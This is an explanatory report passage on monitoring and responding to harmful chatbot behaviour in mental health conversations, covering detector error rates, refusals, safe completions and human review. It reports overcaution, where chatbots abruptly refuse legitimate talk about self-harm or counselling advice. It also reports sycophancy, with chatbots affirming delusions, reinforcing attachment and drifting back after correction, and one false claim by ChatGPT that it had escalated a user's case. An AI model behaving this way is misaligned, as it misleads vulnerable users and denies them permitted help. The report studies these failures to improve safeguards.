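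Conversations can also get worse in different ways. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that concerning chatbot behaviour increased as simulated mental health conversations went on. The conversations fell into four groups: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that persisted, and recovery after a rise. A running score is most useful for gradual escalation. A good message-level classifier might catch early escalation sooner, and in conversations that recover, the score could trigger an alarm just as the chatbot's behaviour is improving.

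Akpinar and colleagues' detectors for eight risky behaviours are probably the closest thing to a monitor for flattery and dependence. Besides attachment reinforcement, they are built to detect promises of unconditional agreement, claims to have emotions, and suggestions that the chatbot can replace human relationships. A classifier that needs little compute screens every reply, and an LLM judge checks the ones it flags. On human-labelled replies, precision averaged 86% and recall 76% across the eight behaviours.

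The system flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies from the people whose delusional conversations Moore and colleagues had studied, and 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a broad collection of chatbot conversations. Such comparisons with ordinary use are rare, but the tenfold gap probably exaggerates how well the system would separate harmful from harmless conversations of similar length. WildChat comes from older models, and the researchers who assembled the delusional material had selected passages where the chatbot behaved badly.

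The behaviours also clustered. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. This supports adding up detections over a conversation, but it doesn't show that one such reply leads to another. If a few conversations contain most of such replies, they will often be next to each other even if the chatbot's behaviour isn't changing.

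Akpinar and colleagues haven't yet combined the detections into a running score with an alarm threshold. They also haven't tested which patterns predict harm to users, which would require following people over time and measuring how they fare.

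## What do these error rates mean among millions of users?

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At that scale, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about eight million people. Far fewer users are in serious distress, so even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms.

### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three kinds of risk appear. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

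| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. For suicide, the message figure includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

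These figures were still in use in August 2026. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning to 900 million weekly users, which gives about 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly. A standard correction shows why:

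true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with 90% recall flags 0.07% of users. The true rate is 0.078% if the detector raises no false alarms, but 0.022%, less than a third as high, if it wrongly flags one harmless user in 2,000. OpenAI doesn't say whether its estimates correct for missed cases and false alarms. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for not describing its method in detail and not committing to regular updates. OpenAI cautions that future figures may not be comparable with these.

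The estimates also count users who show signs of distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. They don't cover insinuation or framing. A user like Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, might not be counted either, since the first row is limited to psychosis and mania. The base rate for most of the harm described in the earlier sections is therefore unknown.

### A worked example with a million users

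Suppose a detector checks one million users in a week, and 0.07% of them, or 700 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is better than most detectors in earlier sections. It catches 630 of the 700 and misses 70. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people, so only about 6% of its 10,623 flags are correct.

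Better recall would hardly change that percentage. If the detector caught all 700, its precision would rise only to 6.5%. Reducing the false positive rate makes a much larger difference, as the table shows for a detector with 90% recall.

| False positive rate | Harmless users flagged per million | Precision at a base rate of 0.07% | Precision at a base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 100,000 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
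| 1% | About 10,000 | 6% | 12% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 39% | 57% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 86% | 93% |

At the lower base rate, at least half of the detector's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,600 harmless users. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease and accepting some false positives to keep recall useful.

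The false positive rates in earlier sections can't simply go into this table, because researchers usually choose harmless test cases that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Most people who ask a chatbot about recipes or spreadsheets would never trigger a detector for psychosis. Suppose one user in 20 discusses their feelings in a given week, and a detector wrongly flags 15% of those users and nobody else. Its false positive rate is then 0.75% among all users, but would be 15% in a test made up of emotional conversations.

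A flag that is right 6% of the time can still be useful, because a flagged user is about 85 times as likely as the average user to be showing these signs. That may justify a slower and more expensive check. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 567 of the 630 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,993 false ones, for a precision of 85%. But a novelist writing a suicidal character could easily trigger both detectors. If the second detector also flagged a fifth of the false alarms, precision would be only 22%.

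The second check can't recover the 70 people whom the first detector missed. At 900 million users, the same miss rate would mean 63,000 people missed a week. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on safeguards failing in practice.

### Errors per message, per conversation and per user

The 1% in the worked example is the share of harmless users the detector flags in a week. Researchers more often report errors per message or per conversation, and those rates can look much better than they are.

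If a classifier's errors were independent, one that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would raise at least one false flag in about 18% of harmless 200-message conversations, by the earlier formula for long conversations. Under the same assumption, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag about 18% of harmless users who have 20 conversations in a week. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users each week would flag about 41% of them at least once over a year.

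The base rate also depends on whether we count users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages contain signs of psychosis or mania, or 100 in a million. A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of those messages and about 1,000 others. Its precision would be 8%, only slightly better than the 6% in the worked example, even though its false positive rate is ten times lower.

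Errors aren't independent, because messages in one conversation share a writer, a subject and often a style. Whatever misleads a classifier once is likely to mislead it again. A nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger a false alarm with every question, while someone planning a holiday may never trigger one.

This clustering can greatly reduce the share of conversations that contain a false flag. Suppose all the classifier's errors fall in 1% of harmless conversations, where it wrongly flags one message in ten. It still flags 0.1% of harmless messages overall, but only about 1% of 200-message conversations contain a false flag, compared with 18% if the errors were random. If half the errors cluster in this way and the rest are random, about 10% of those conversations contain one. An operator can't work out this share from the error rate per message, and has to measure it directly.

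Because errors cluster, most users are not wrongly flagged, but the same few people are flagged repeatedly. Waiting for several flags before acting therefore gives those people little protection, as Chiu found with a depression detector.

Long conversations also give a classifier more chances to catch harm. A classifier that recognises only 5% of harmful messages has a 92% chance of flagging at least one in a conversation that contains 50, again assuming independent errors. The extra chances won't help much when the harm comes from repetition, because a classifier that passes the first of many similar messages will probably pass the rest.

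### When experts disagree about the right answer

These calculations assume that somebody knows which cases are harmful. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 chatbot replies in serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two clinicians each approved of half the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each approved of 80%, they would agree 68% of the time, almost as often as the lower of OpenAI's figures. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but doesn't give the share of replies that clinicians approved of, so readers can't correct for chance.

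Disagreement between clinicians limits how accurate any detector can appear. Suppose each reply has a right answer, and every clinician finds it with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so agreement of 71% to 77% implies that *p* is between about 82% and 87%. A perfect detector would therefore appear wrong 13% to 18% of the time when marked against one clinician's answers, and 5% to 8% of the time when marked against the majority view of three.

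Adding clinicians would make the labels more accurate only if there is a right answer. Some of the disagreement may be about values, such as how firmly a chatbot should contradict a frightened person, and a vote on that would set a policy. The rule for combining votes can also change the results considerably, as Areias and colleagues found when they required a majority of psychologists to raise a concern instead of just one.

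OpenAI's clinicians judged replies, not whether users were ill, so their disagreement doesn't translate directly into errors in the prevalence estimates. People would also agree about the vast majority of ordinary chats, but even a little disagreement matters when harm is rare. If experts disputed the labels of 0.1% of the harmless users in the worked example, that would be about 1,000 people, more than the 700 who show signs of psychosis or mania. An operator would have to settle those cases first to tell whether a detector's false positive rate was 0.1% or close to zero.

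What later happens to users doesn't always provide a clear label either. The Observer describes a man named Jim, whom doctors sectioned in April 2025 after he damaged a neighbour's property and begged the police to take him to jail. His doctors now believe extended chatbot use caused a psychotic episode. Jim had suspected the chatbot and tried to explain this to his family and doctors, but it took months for anyone else to make the connection.

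Recall is hard to measure because researchers have to find the cases that the detector missed, which means reading conversations it didn't flag. At a base rate of 0.07%, they would have to review the conversations of about 143,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 with signs of psychosis or mania.

### How many flags can people read?

A detector with the error rates in the worked example would flag about 9.6 million of 900 million users every week. If each reviewer spent five minutes on a flag and worked 40 hours a week, OpenAI would need about 20,000 reviewers. Long conversations, such as Brooks's of about a million words, would probably take more than five minutes to review.

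Even a detector that made no mistakes would flag 630,000 people a week for psychosis and mania alone, enough work for about 1,300 reviewers.

The available accounts of OpenAI's safety reviewers describe much smaller operations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, who used to do this kind of work, felt as though she was reading people's diaries for a living.

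OpenAI's own pages are consistent with that. According to *Helping people when they need it most*, conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others go to "a small team" with the authority to ban accounts. The job advertisement *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that works around the clock on the highest-priority cases requiring human judgement. *Transparency and content moderation* says only that staff "may review" flagged content, so a flag doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the conversation.

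In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Many more people read ChatGPT conversations for another purpose. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people were reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts their number in the hundreds. Their job isn't to spot users in danger. If 500 people switched to safety review, they could read 240,000 flags a week at five minutes each, or 2.5% of the 9.6 million.

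OpenAI's alignment research blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations for bad behaviour by the company's models, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. Some of the problems they found were implied only by slight changes in tone, and a few seemed imperceptible to the users. This is encouraging for detecting implicit harm, but it makes labelling harder, because people may struggle to confirm a fault that the user couldn't perceive. False alarms matter less when a company is looking for patterns across millions of conversations than when it is deciding whether one person is in danger.

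### How the four approaches compare

How much text an approach can use largely determines what it typically misses. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots responding to teenagers processed each message separately and failed to recognise when several symptoms together indicated a crisis. Nolan (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready*, similarly writes that models recognise clear statements of crisis but are less reliable when the risk is indirect or builds gradually. Both findings concern chatbots' replies, but a classifier that reads one message at a time has the same limitation.

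False alarm rates are much harder to compare. The ones in the table below can't be used to rank the approaches because they come from different tests, which variously count comments, chatbot messages, whole conversations and arguments between people. A test's difficulty can also affect the error rate as much as the system's quality does. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

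| Approach | What it uses | Typical misses | False alarms (different tests, not a ranking) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and topic lists | The words or subject of one message | Insinuation, flattery, guilt and disguised spellings | 16% of harmless comments in Shukla and colleagues' test of AutoMod, which is not a pure list | Very little computing for a word list; a topic list usually needs a model |
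| Message-level classifiers | One message, or a prompt and its reply | Harm that nobody has defined as a category, and harm that comes from repetition | 12% of non-matching messages in the random half of Moore and colleagues' check | A model has to score every message, though AERIC's monitor slowed replies by only about 2% |
| Conversation-level checks | A transcript, a recent window or a summary | Remarks outside the window or summary, and the moment when risk begins | 15% of safe simulated conversations in Areias and colleagues' test; 3% to 90% of harmless companion chats in Ren and colleagues' test, depending on the model | High if a judge rereads the transcript at every turn; the operator also has to keep private messages or notes |
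| Trajectory-level monitors | A score carried from turn to turn | Harm that stays at a low, steady level, and anything the turn-by-turn scores overlook | 27% to 34% of civil online discussions with Gemma2 9B in Kim and colleagues' test | Little beyond scoring each turn, unless the software reprocesses earlier turns |

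## What should a system do once it detects such harm?

Once a detector flags a reply, the operator has to decide what the user gets instead. Chatbots most often give a fixed refusal, which developers designed for people who ask for something dangerous.

### Why refusal fits badly

Suppose a filter catches the companion chatbot's "It's fine, I'll just wait here until you're back" and replaces it with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The user only said good night and didn't request anything, so the refusal makes no sense and may come across as a rebuke. A refusal could do more damage to the man who suspects his sister. If a chatbot that has agreed with him for three hundred messages suddenly won't discuss her, he may conclude that someone has tampered with it.

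The subject itself is often legitimate. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation tools on 258 transcripts of counselling conversations. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material as unsafe, and about 90% of those flags fell under "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Counsellors often make suggestions, so a chatbot that refused whenever Llama Guard flagged something would repeatedly interrupt ordinary support.

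The flags were also nearly useless for finding bad counselling. Llama Guard caught 34% of counsellors' harmful replies, and its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed) was 51%, which implies that it also flagged about 33% of the acceptable replies. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 9% of the harmful replies and ShieldGemma 3%. A small model that the researchers trained on mental health examples caught 51%, with an implied false positive rate of 35%. At these error rates, many interventions will reach people who don't need them, so an operator should prefer responses that do little harm when the flag is wrong.

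### How users experience blocked subjects

In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, a study of people who use AI chatbots for mental health, most participants found the chatbots kind, patient and non-judgmental. According to PsyPost's *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an emotional sanctuary*, "the only distressing experiences" they reported came when safety guardrails left them feeling rejected at a vulnerable moment. Some chatbots abruptly switched to scripted replies or told the user to seek human help.

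That finding probably makes guardrails look worse than they are. A refusal hurts at once, and the user knows what caused it. A user who has been flattered into a false belief by a chatbot may describe the experience as wonderful, so interviews will reveal the harm of blocking more easily than the harm of agreement.

Adolescents who self-injure have made similar complaints. One participant in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* said several therapy chatbots wouldn't continue a conversation about self-injury, "and sometimes I need to talk about it". When chatbots did respond, participants often found the advice generic, and some described replies that were inappropriate or wrong, so lifting the block would not have been enough to give them good support.

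A systematic review, *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, describes models that ended conversations about suicide without explanation and left users feeling abandoned or disoriented. Ni and Yang, in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and propose that chatbots should end such conversations compassionately. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often a refusal makes someone's distress worse.

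### Answering the safe part of a request

OpenAI has partly replaced refusals with what it calls safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the change with an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. o3 gave full instructions for igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance when the question used neutral technical language, but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded more suspicious. It had learned to judge the request, whose wording was a poor guide to the danger.

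Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a polite refusal with reasons and alternatives. Further training then rewards each reply according to

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the reply follows OpenAI's written policy for that category of harm. Helpfulness counts either doing what the user asked or supporting the user's wellbeing in another way. A dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is.

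Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The first two models in the table differ only in their safety training, but o3 and GPT-5 Thinking also differ in many other ways.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
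| GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe completions | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Judging the reply is the right approach for implicit harm because it works even when the user hasn't asked for anything. But the safety score covers only what the policy mentions. Suppose a user claims to have a revolutionary formula, and the model could reply in three ways. The scores in this example are invented.

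| Reply | Helpfulness | Reward if the policy ignores flattery | Reward if the policy penalises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This will change mathematics forever." | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Points out an error in the second step | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 |
| "I can't discuss this." | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 |

Under the first policy, training would favour the flattery, unless whoever scores helpfulness already marks it down. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on illicit, erotic and hateful material and on requests for private data, so their results don't show how it handles tone or distress.

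### Rewriting the reply, or correcting the model

An operator can also have a second model rewrite a flagged reply before the user sees it. The operator might instruct it to keep the information and remove any guilt, so the companion's bedtime message becomes "Good night, sleep well." A false alarm does little harm, because the user still gets a sensible answer. This method suits a reply whose only fault is its tone. It helps the suspicious brother much less, because a cooler version of "Trust your instincts" still supports his suspicion.

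Changing what the chatbot says about his sister requires correcting the chatbot itself, usually by adding an instruction. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and users with delusions and distress. The models recognised distress but often failed to act on it. Explicit guidance on how to respond helped, but simple instructions backfired.

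Even when a correction works, it may not last. In November 2026, Kartikay Luthra published experiments with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model, using simulated users with delusional beliefs. Luthra tried three corrections during the conversations:

- telling the model, at the fourth turn, to be honest
- telling the model that its engagement had made the user more confident
- having the model assess its own behaviour partway through

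After each correction, the models openly disagreed with the simulated user, but they always drifted back to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the user returned to the subject.

The models could recognise the problem, since they correctly criticised the same claims outside the conversation. Luthra also checked whether the models were deferring to expertise or reacting to emotion, but neither stating the user's seniority nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect. In six scenarios where the speaker was another AI agent, the models were more critical of both the claims and the speaker.

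Luthra's best explanation is that a model bases each reply partly on its own earlier ones, so a brief correction can't outweigh many turns of agreement. Luthra hasn't tested this. In the earlier analysis of real chat logs, a chatbot's own past messages did most to sustain delusional talk, which fits the explanation, but that evidence was correlational. Researchers could test it directly by replacing the agreeable replies in the transcript with neutral ones and checking whether the correction then lasted. The experiments also had small samples, and Luthra ran most of the corrections on Haiku 5.5 alone.

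A larger experiment supports part of this. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The test covered four commercial systems and three versions of a small open model, with 100 questions based on false assumptions and 100 unethical requests. Every model gave way more often as conversations got longer. Where Huang could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position even when the reply conceded, so the model hadn't simply lost track of the facts.

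In Huang's test, emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving way, but in Luthra's, removing emotional content made no clear difference. Luthra's result comes from a small sample on one model, so Huang's is probably the better guide.

If corrections wear off, an operator could repeat them at every turn, but users would soon tire of a chatbot that restates its doubts in every message and could switch to another.

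### Switching models or suggesting a break

The system can also switch to a different model when a conversation's risk score passes a threshold. The second model can be slower and more expensive because it handles only a small share of conversations.

The best evidence on switching models mid-conversation is indirect. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-5.4 continued real delusional conversations that included the earlier chatbot's flattery, as a replacement model would after a switch. It still did much better than GPT-4o.

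If the system switches to another model, the choice of replacement matters. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested how five models respond to delusional beliefs. Grok and Gemini did worst, according to 404 Media, while Claude and the newest GPT model in the test were safest and became more cautious as the conversations went on. Models therefore don't inevitably drift towards agreement in long conversations. A sudden change of personality could still distress someone who has grown attached to the first model, much as a refusal can.

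Suggesting a break is simpler, since it needs only a timer. ChatGPT may suggest one after extended use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which gives no figures on whether people take the advice or feel better afterwards. Time is a crude signal, because a novelist who works with a chatbot all afternoon gets the same reminder as someone whom the conversation is harming, though the reminder barely inconveniences the novelist.

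A break also doesn't change the transcript, so if Luthra's explanation is right, a chatbot that has been affirming a delusion will probably continue when the user returns to the same conversation. Any benefit would have to come from what the user does during the break. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model gets evidence only from the bot, but a person who closes the app can sleep or describe the idea to a friend.

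### Bringing in another person

Moore, who led the study of 19 people's chat logs, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* that chatbots lack ways to slow a spiralling conversation or to route an unstable person towards help. OpenAI began to introduce one such route in May 2026. Trusted Contact lets an adult ChatGPT user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. It then works as follows:

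1. Automated systems flag a conversation in which the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no chat details.

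Trusted Contact intrudes less than an alert to a stranger would, because the user chooses the contact and gets a warning first. OpenAI hasn't published data on how often alerts are right or what happens after them. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would not have helped Allan Brooks, and a friend who receives an alert learns nothing about how the chatbot has been behaving.

Outside testers from Common Sense Media's research institute have examined the similar alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the result and notes that OpenAI disputed the findings. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* says the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and none produced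 an alert. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

The institute infers that alerts depend more on a user's accumulated history than on the severity of any single message. This design would reduce false alarms, for the same reasons a running score does, but it would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. OpenAI also has people review possible alerts to parents, so either the software or the reviewers could have held back the missing alerts.

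OpenAI's human reviewers can dismiss a flag, escalate it or ban the account, though users can appeal against a ban. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible threat to others. These measures suit someone planning violence, but when the chatbot has flattered a user into a delusion, a ban penalises the person it harmed and leaves the chatbot unchanged for everyone else. It would be more useful to send the conversation to the people who train the model, although reviewers can read only a small share of flags.

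Users also need a working way to report a chatbot. After Adler read how ChatGPT falsely assured Brooks that it had escalated his case, his first recommendation to AI companies was not to mislead users about what their products can do.

### Training the behaviour out

Filters and alerts act after a model has produced something harmful. Training can reduce how much harmful output the model produces, without delaying replies or requiring anyone to store conversations for monitoring.

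The two approaches work well together, but training also changes how often a filter's flags are correct. If training cuts the share of harmful conversations from 2% to 0.4%, and the made-up filter from the start keeps its 80% recall and 5% false positive rate, the share of its flags that are correct falls from about 25% to about 6%.

| Per 10,000 conversations | Harmful, with no filter | Harmful, missed by the filter | Harmless, wrongly flagged | Precision |
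|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| After training | 40 | 8 | 498 | 6% |

Training alone does as much good here as the filter alone, and combining them does far better than either. But after training, only one flag in 17 is correct, so a drastic response to each flag is harder to justify. The calculation also assumes that the filter still catches the same share of the remaining harm. Training probably removes the most obvious cases first, which would lower recall.

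In May 2026, OpenAI reported more safe responses in long conversations about distress, with a 50% gain for suicide and self-harm. These are the clearest laboratory results on such conversations. OpenAI built the training behind these gains on safe completions, so the method now extends to some conversations about distress, which Yuan and colleagues hadn't tested.

Outside tests also suggest that newer models flatter less. OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of GPT-4o were too flattering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the public chat interface and some through the programming interface that researchers usually test. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface.

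Models still vary widely in how often they give in to a user who repeats a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user insisted on the same false statement throughout a conversation, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed it. The best of the seven models almost never gave in, which shows that developers can build a chatbot that resists this pressure. However, it is easier for a chatbot to be firm about the number of sides a square has than about a user's family.

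Training can also overshoot. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats or small disagreements even when the user is simply right, and suspects that efforts to avoid sycophancy may be the cause. This is one user's impression, but it describes the training equivalent of a false alarm. A test that counts only sycophantic replies would record this behavior as an improvement.

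Companies have a commercial reason to keep some flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which sycophantic replies made people more likely to think they were in the right and to say they would use the chatbot again. The researchers propose auditing models for sycophancy before release.

### Who decides how a chatbot may speak?

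Many adults enjoy a warm chatbot and know they are talking to a machine. Several people in the mental health study said that warmth helped them through difficult times. A company that makes its chatbot less warm for everyone to protect a small minority takes that benefit from the rest without asking them.

The gentler alternatives raise a similar worry. *AI induced psychosis*, an investigation that supplied Luthra's simulated users, includes a therapeutic standard that favours gentle, open-ended questions over direct confrontation. One commenter on the investigation objects that this trains a model to manipulate people out of their ideas when it could tell them plainly that they are wrong.

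Standards for tone are also vague, which gives the company applying them a lot of discretion. There is no measurable point where encouragement becomes flattery, and OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on roughly a quarter of the replies they reviewed.

The most serious objection is that companies would end up judging what their users believe. A system that intervenes in delusions must distinguish them from religious experiences, unorthodox theories and correct suspicions, such as a user's belief that relatives are plotting against them when they are. A mistaken judgement could lead to a note about the user's mental state or a message to a friend, and the user might have no way to contest it.

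Rules for how the chatbot talks can address much of this without restricting what the user says. OpenAI's rules for users under 18, for example, bar the model from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, implying that it has a body, or claiming to be conscious. A teenager can still declare love to the chatbot, or insist that it is alive, without breaking any rule. Software can check compliance by looking for specific statements in the chatbot's replies, as Akpinar and colleagues' detectors do, without judging what the teenager believes. Getting a chatbot to follow such rules is harder than writing them. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

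This answer works less well for agreement, because "You're right" is sycophantic only if the chatbot would otherwise have disagreed, whereas "I'll miss you" breaks a rule about manner whoever hears it. Luthra's experiments suggest a partial solution. An operator could extract the user's claim, present it to the same model without the conversation, and compare that verdict with the one the model gave the user. A large gap would suggest that the model had yielded to the user, and the company wouldn't have to declare the claim true or false. The test would sometimes be wrong, because the user may have given good evidence during the conversation. The verdict on the isolated claim would also still reflect how the company trained the model.

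Rules about a chatbot's manner also restrict adults who want a companion chatbot that says it misses them. A company could make the restrained version the default and let adults opt out, which would answer most of the objection that such rules are paternalistic. But the people most attached to a chatbot would probably be among the first to opt out.
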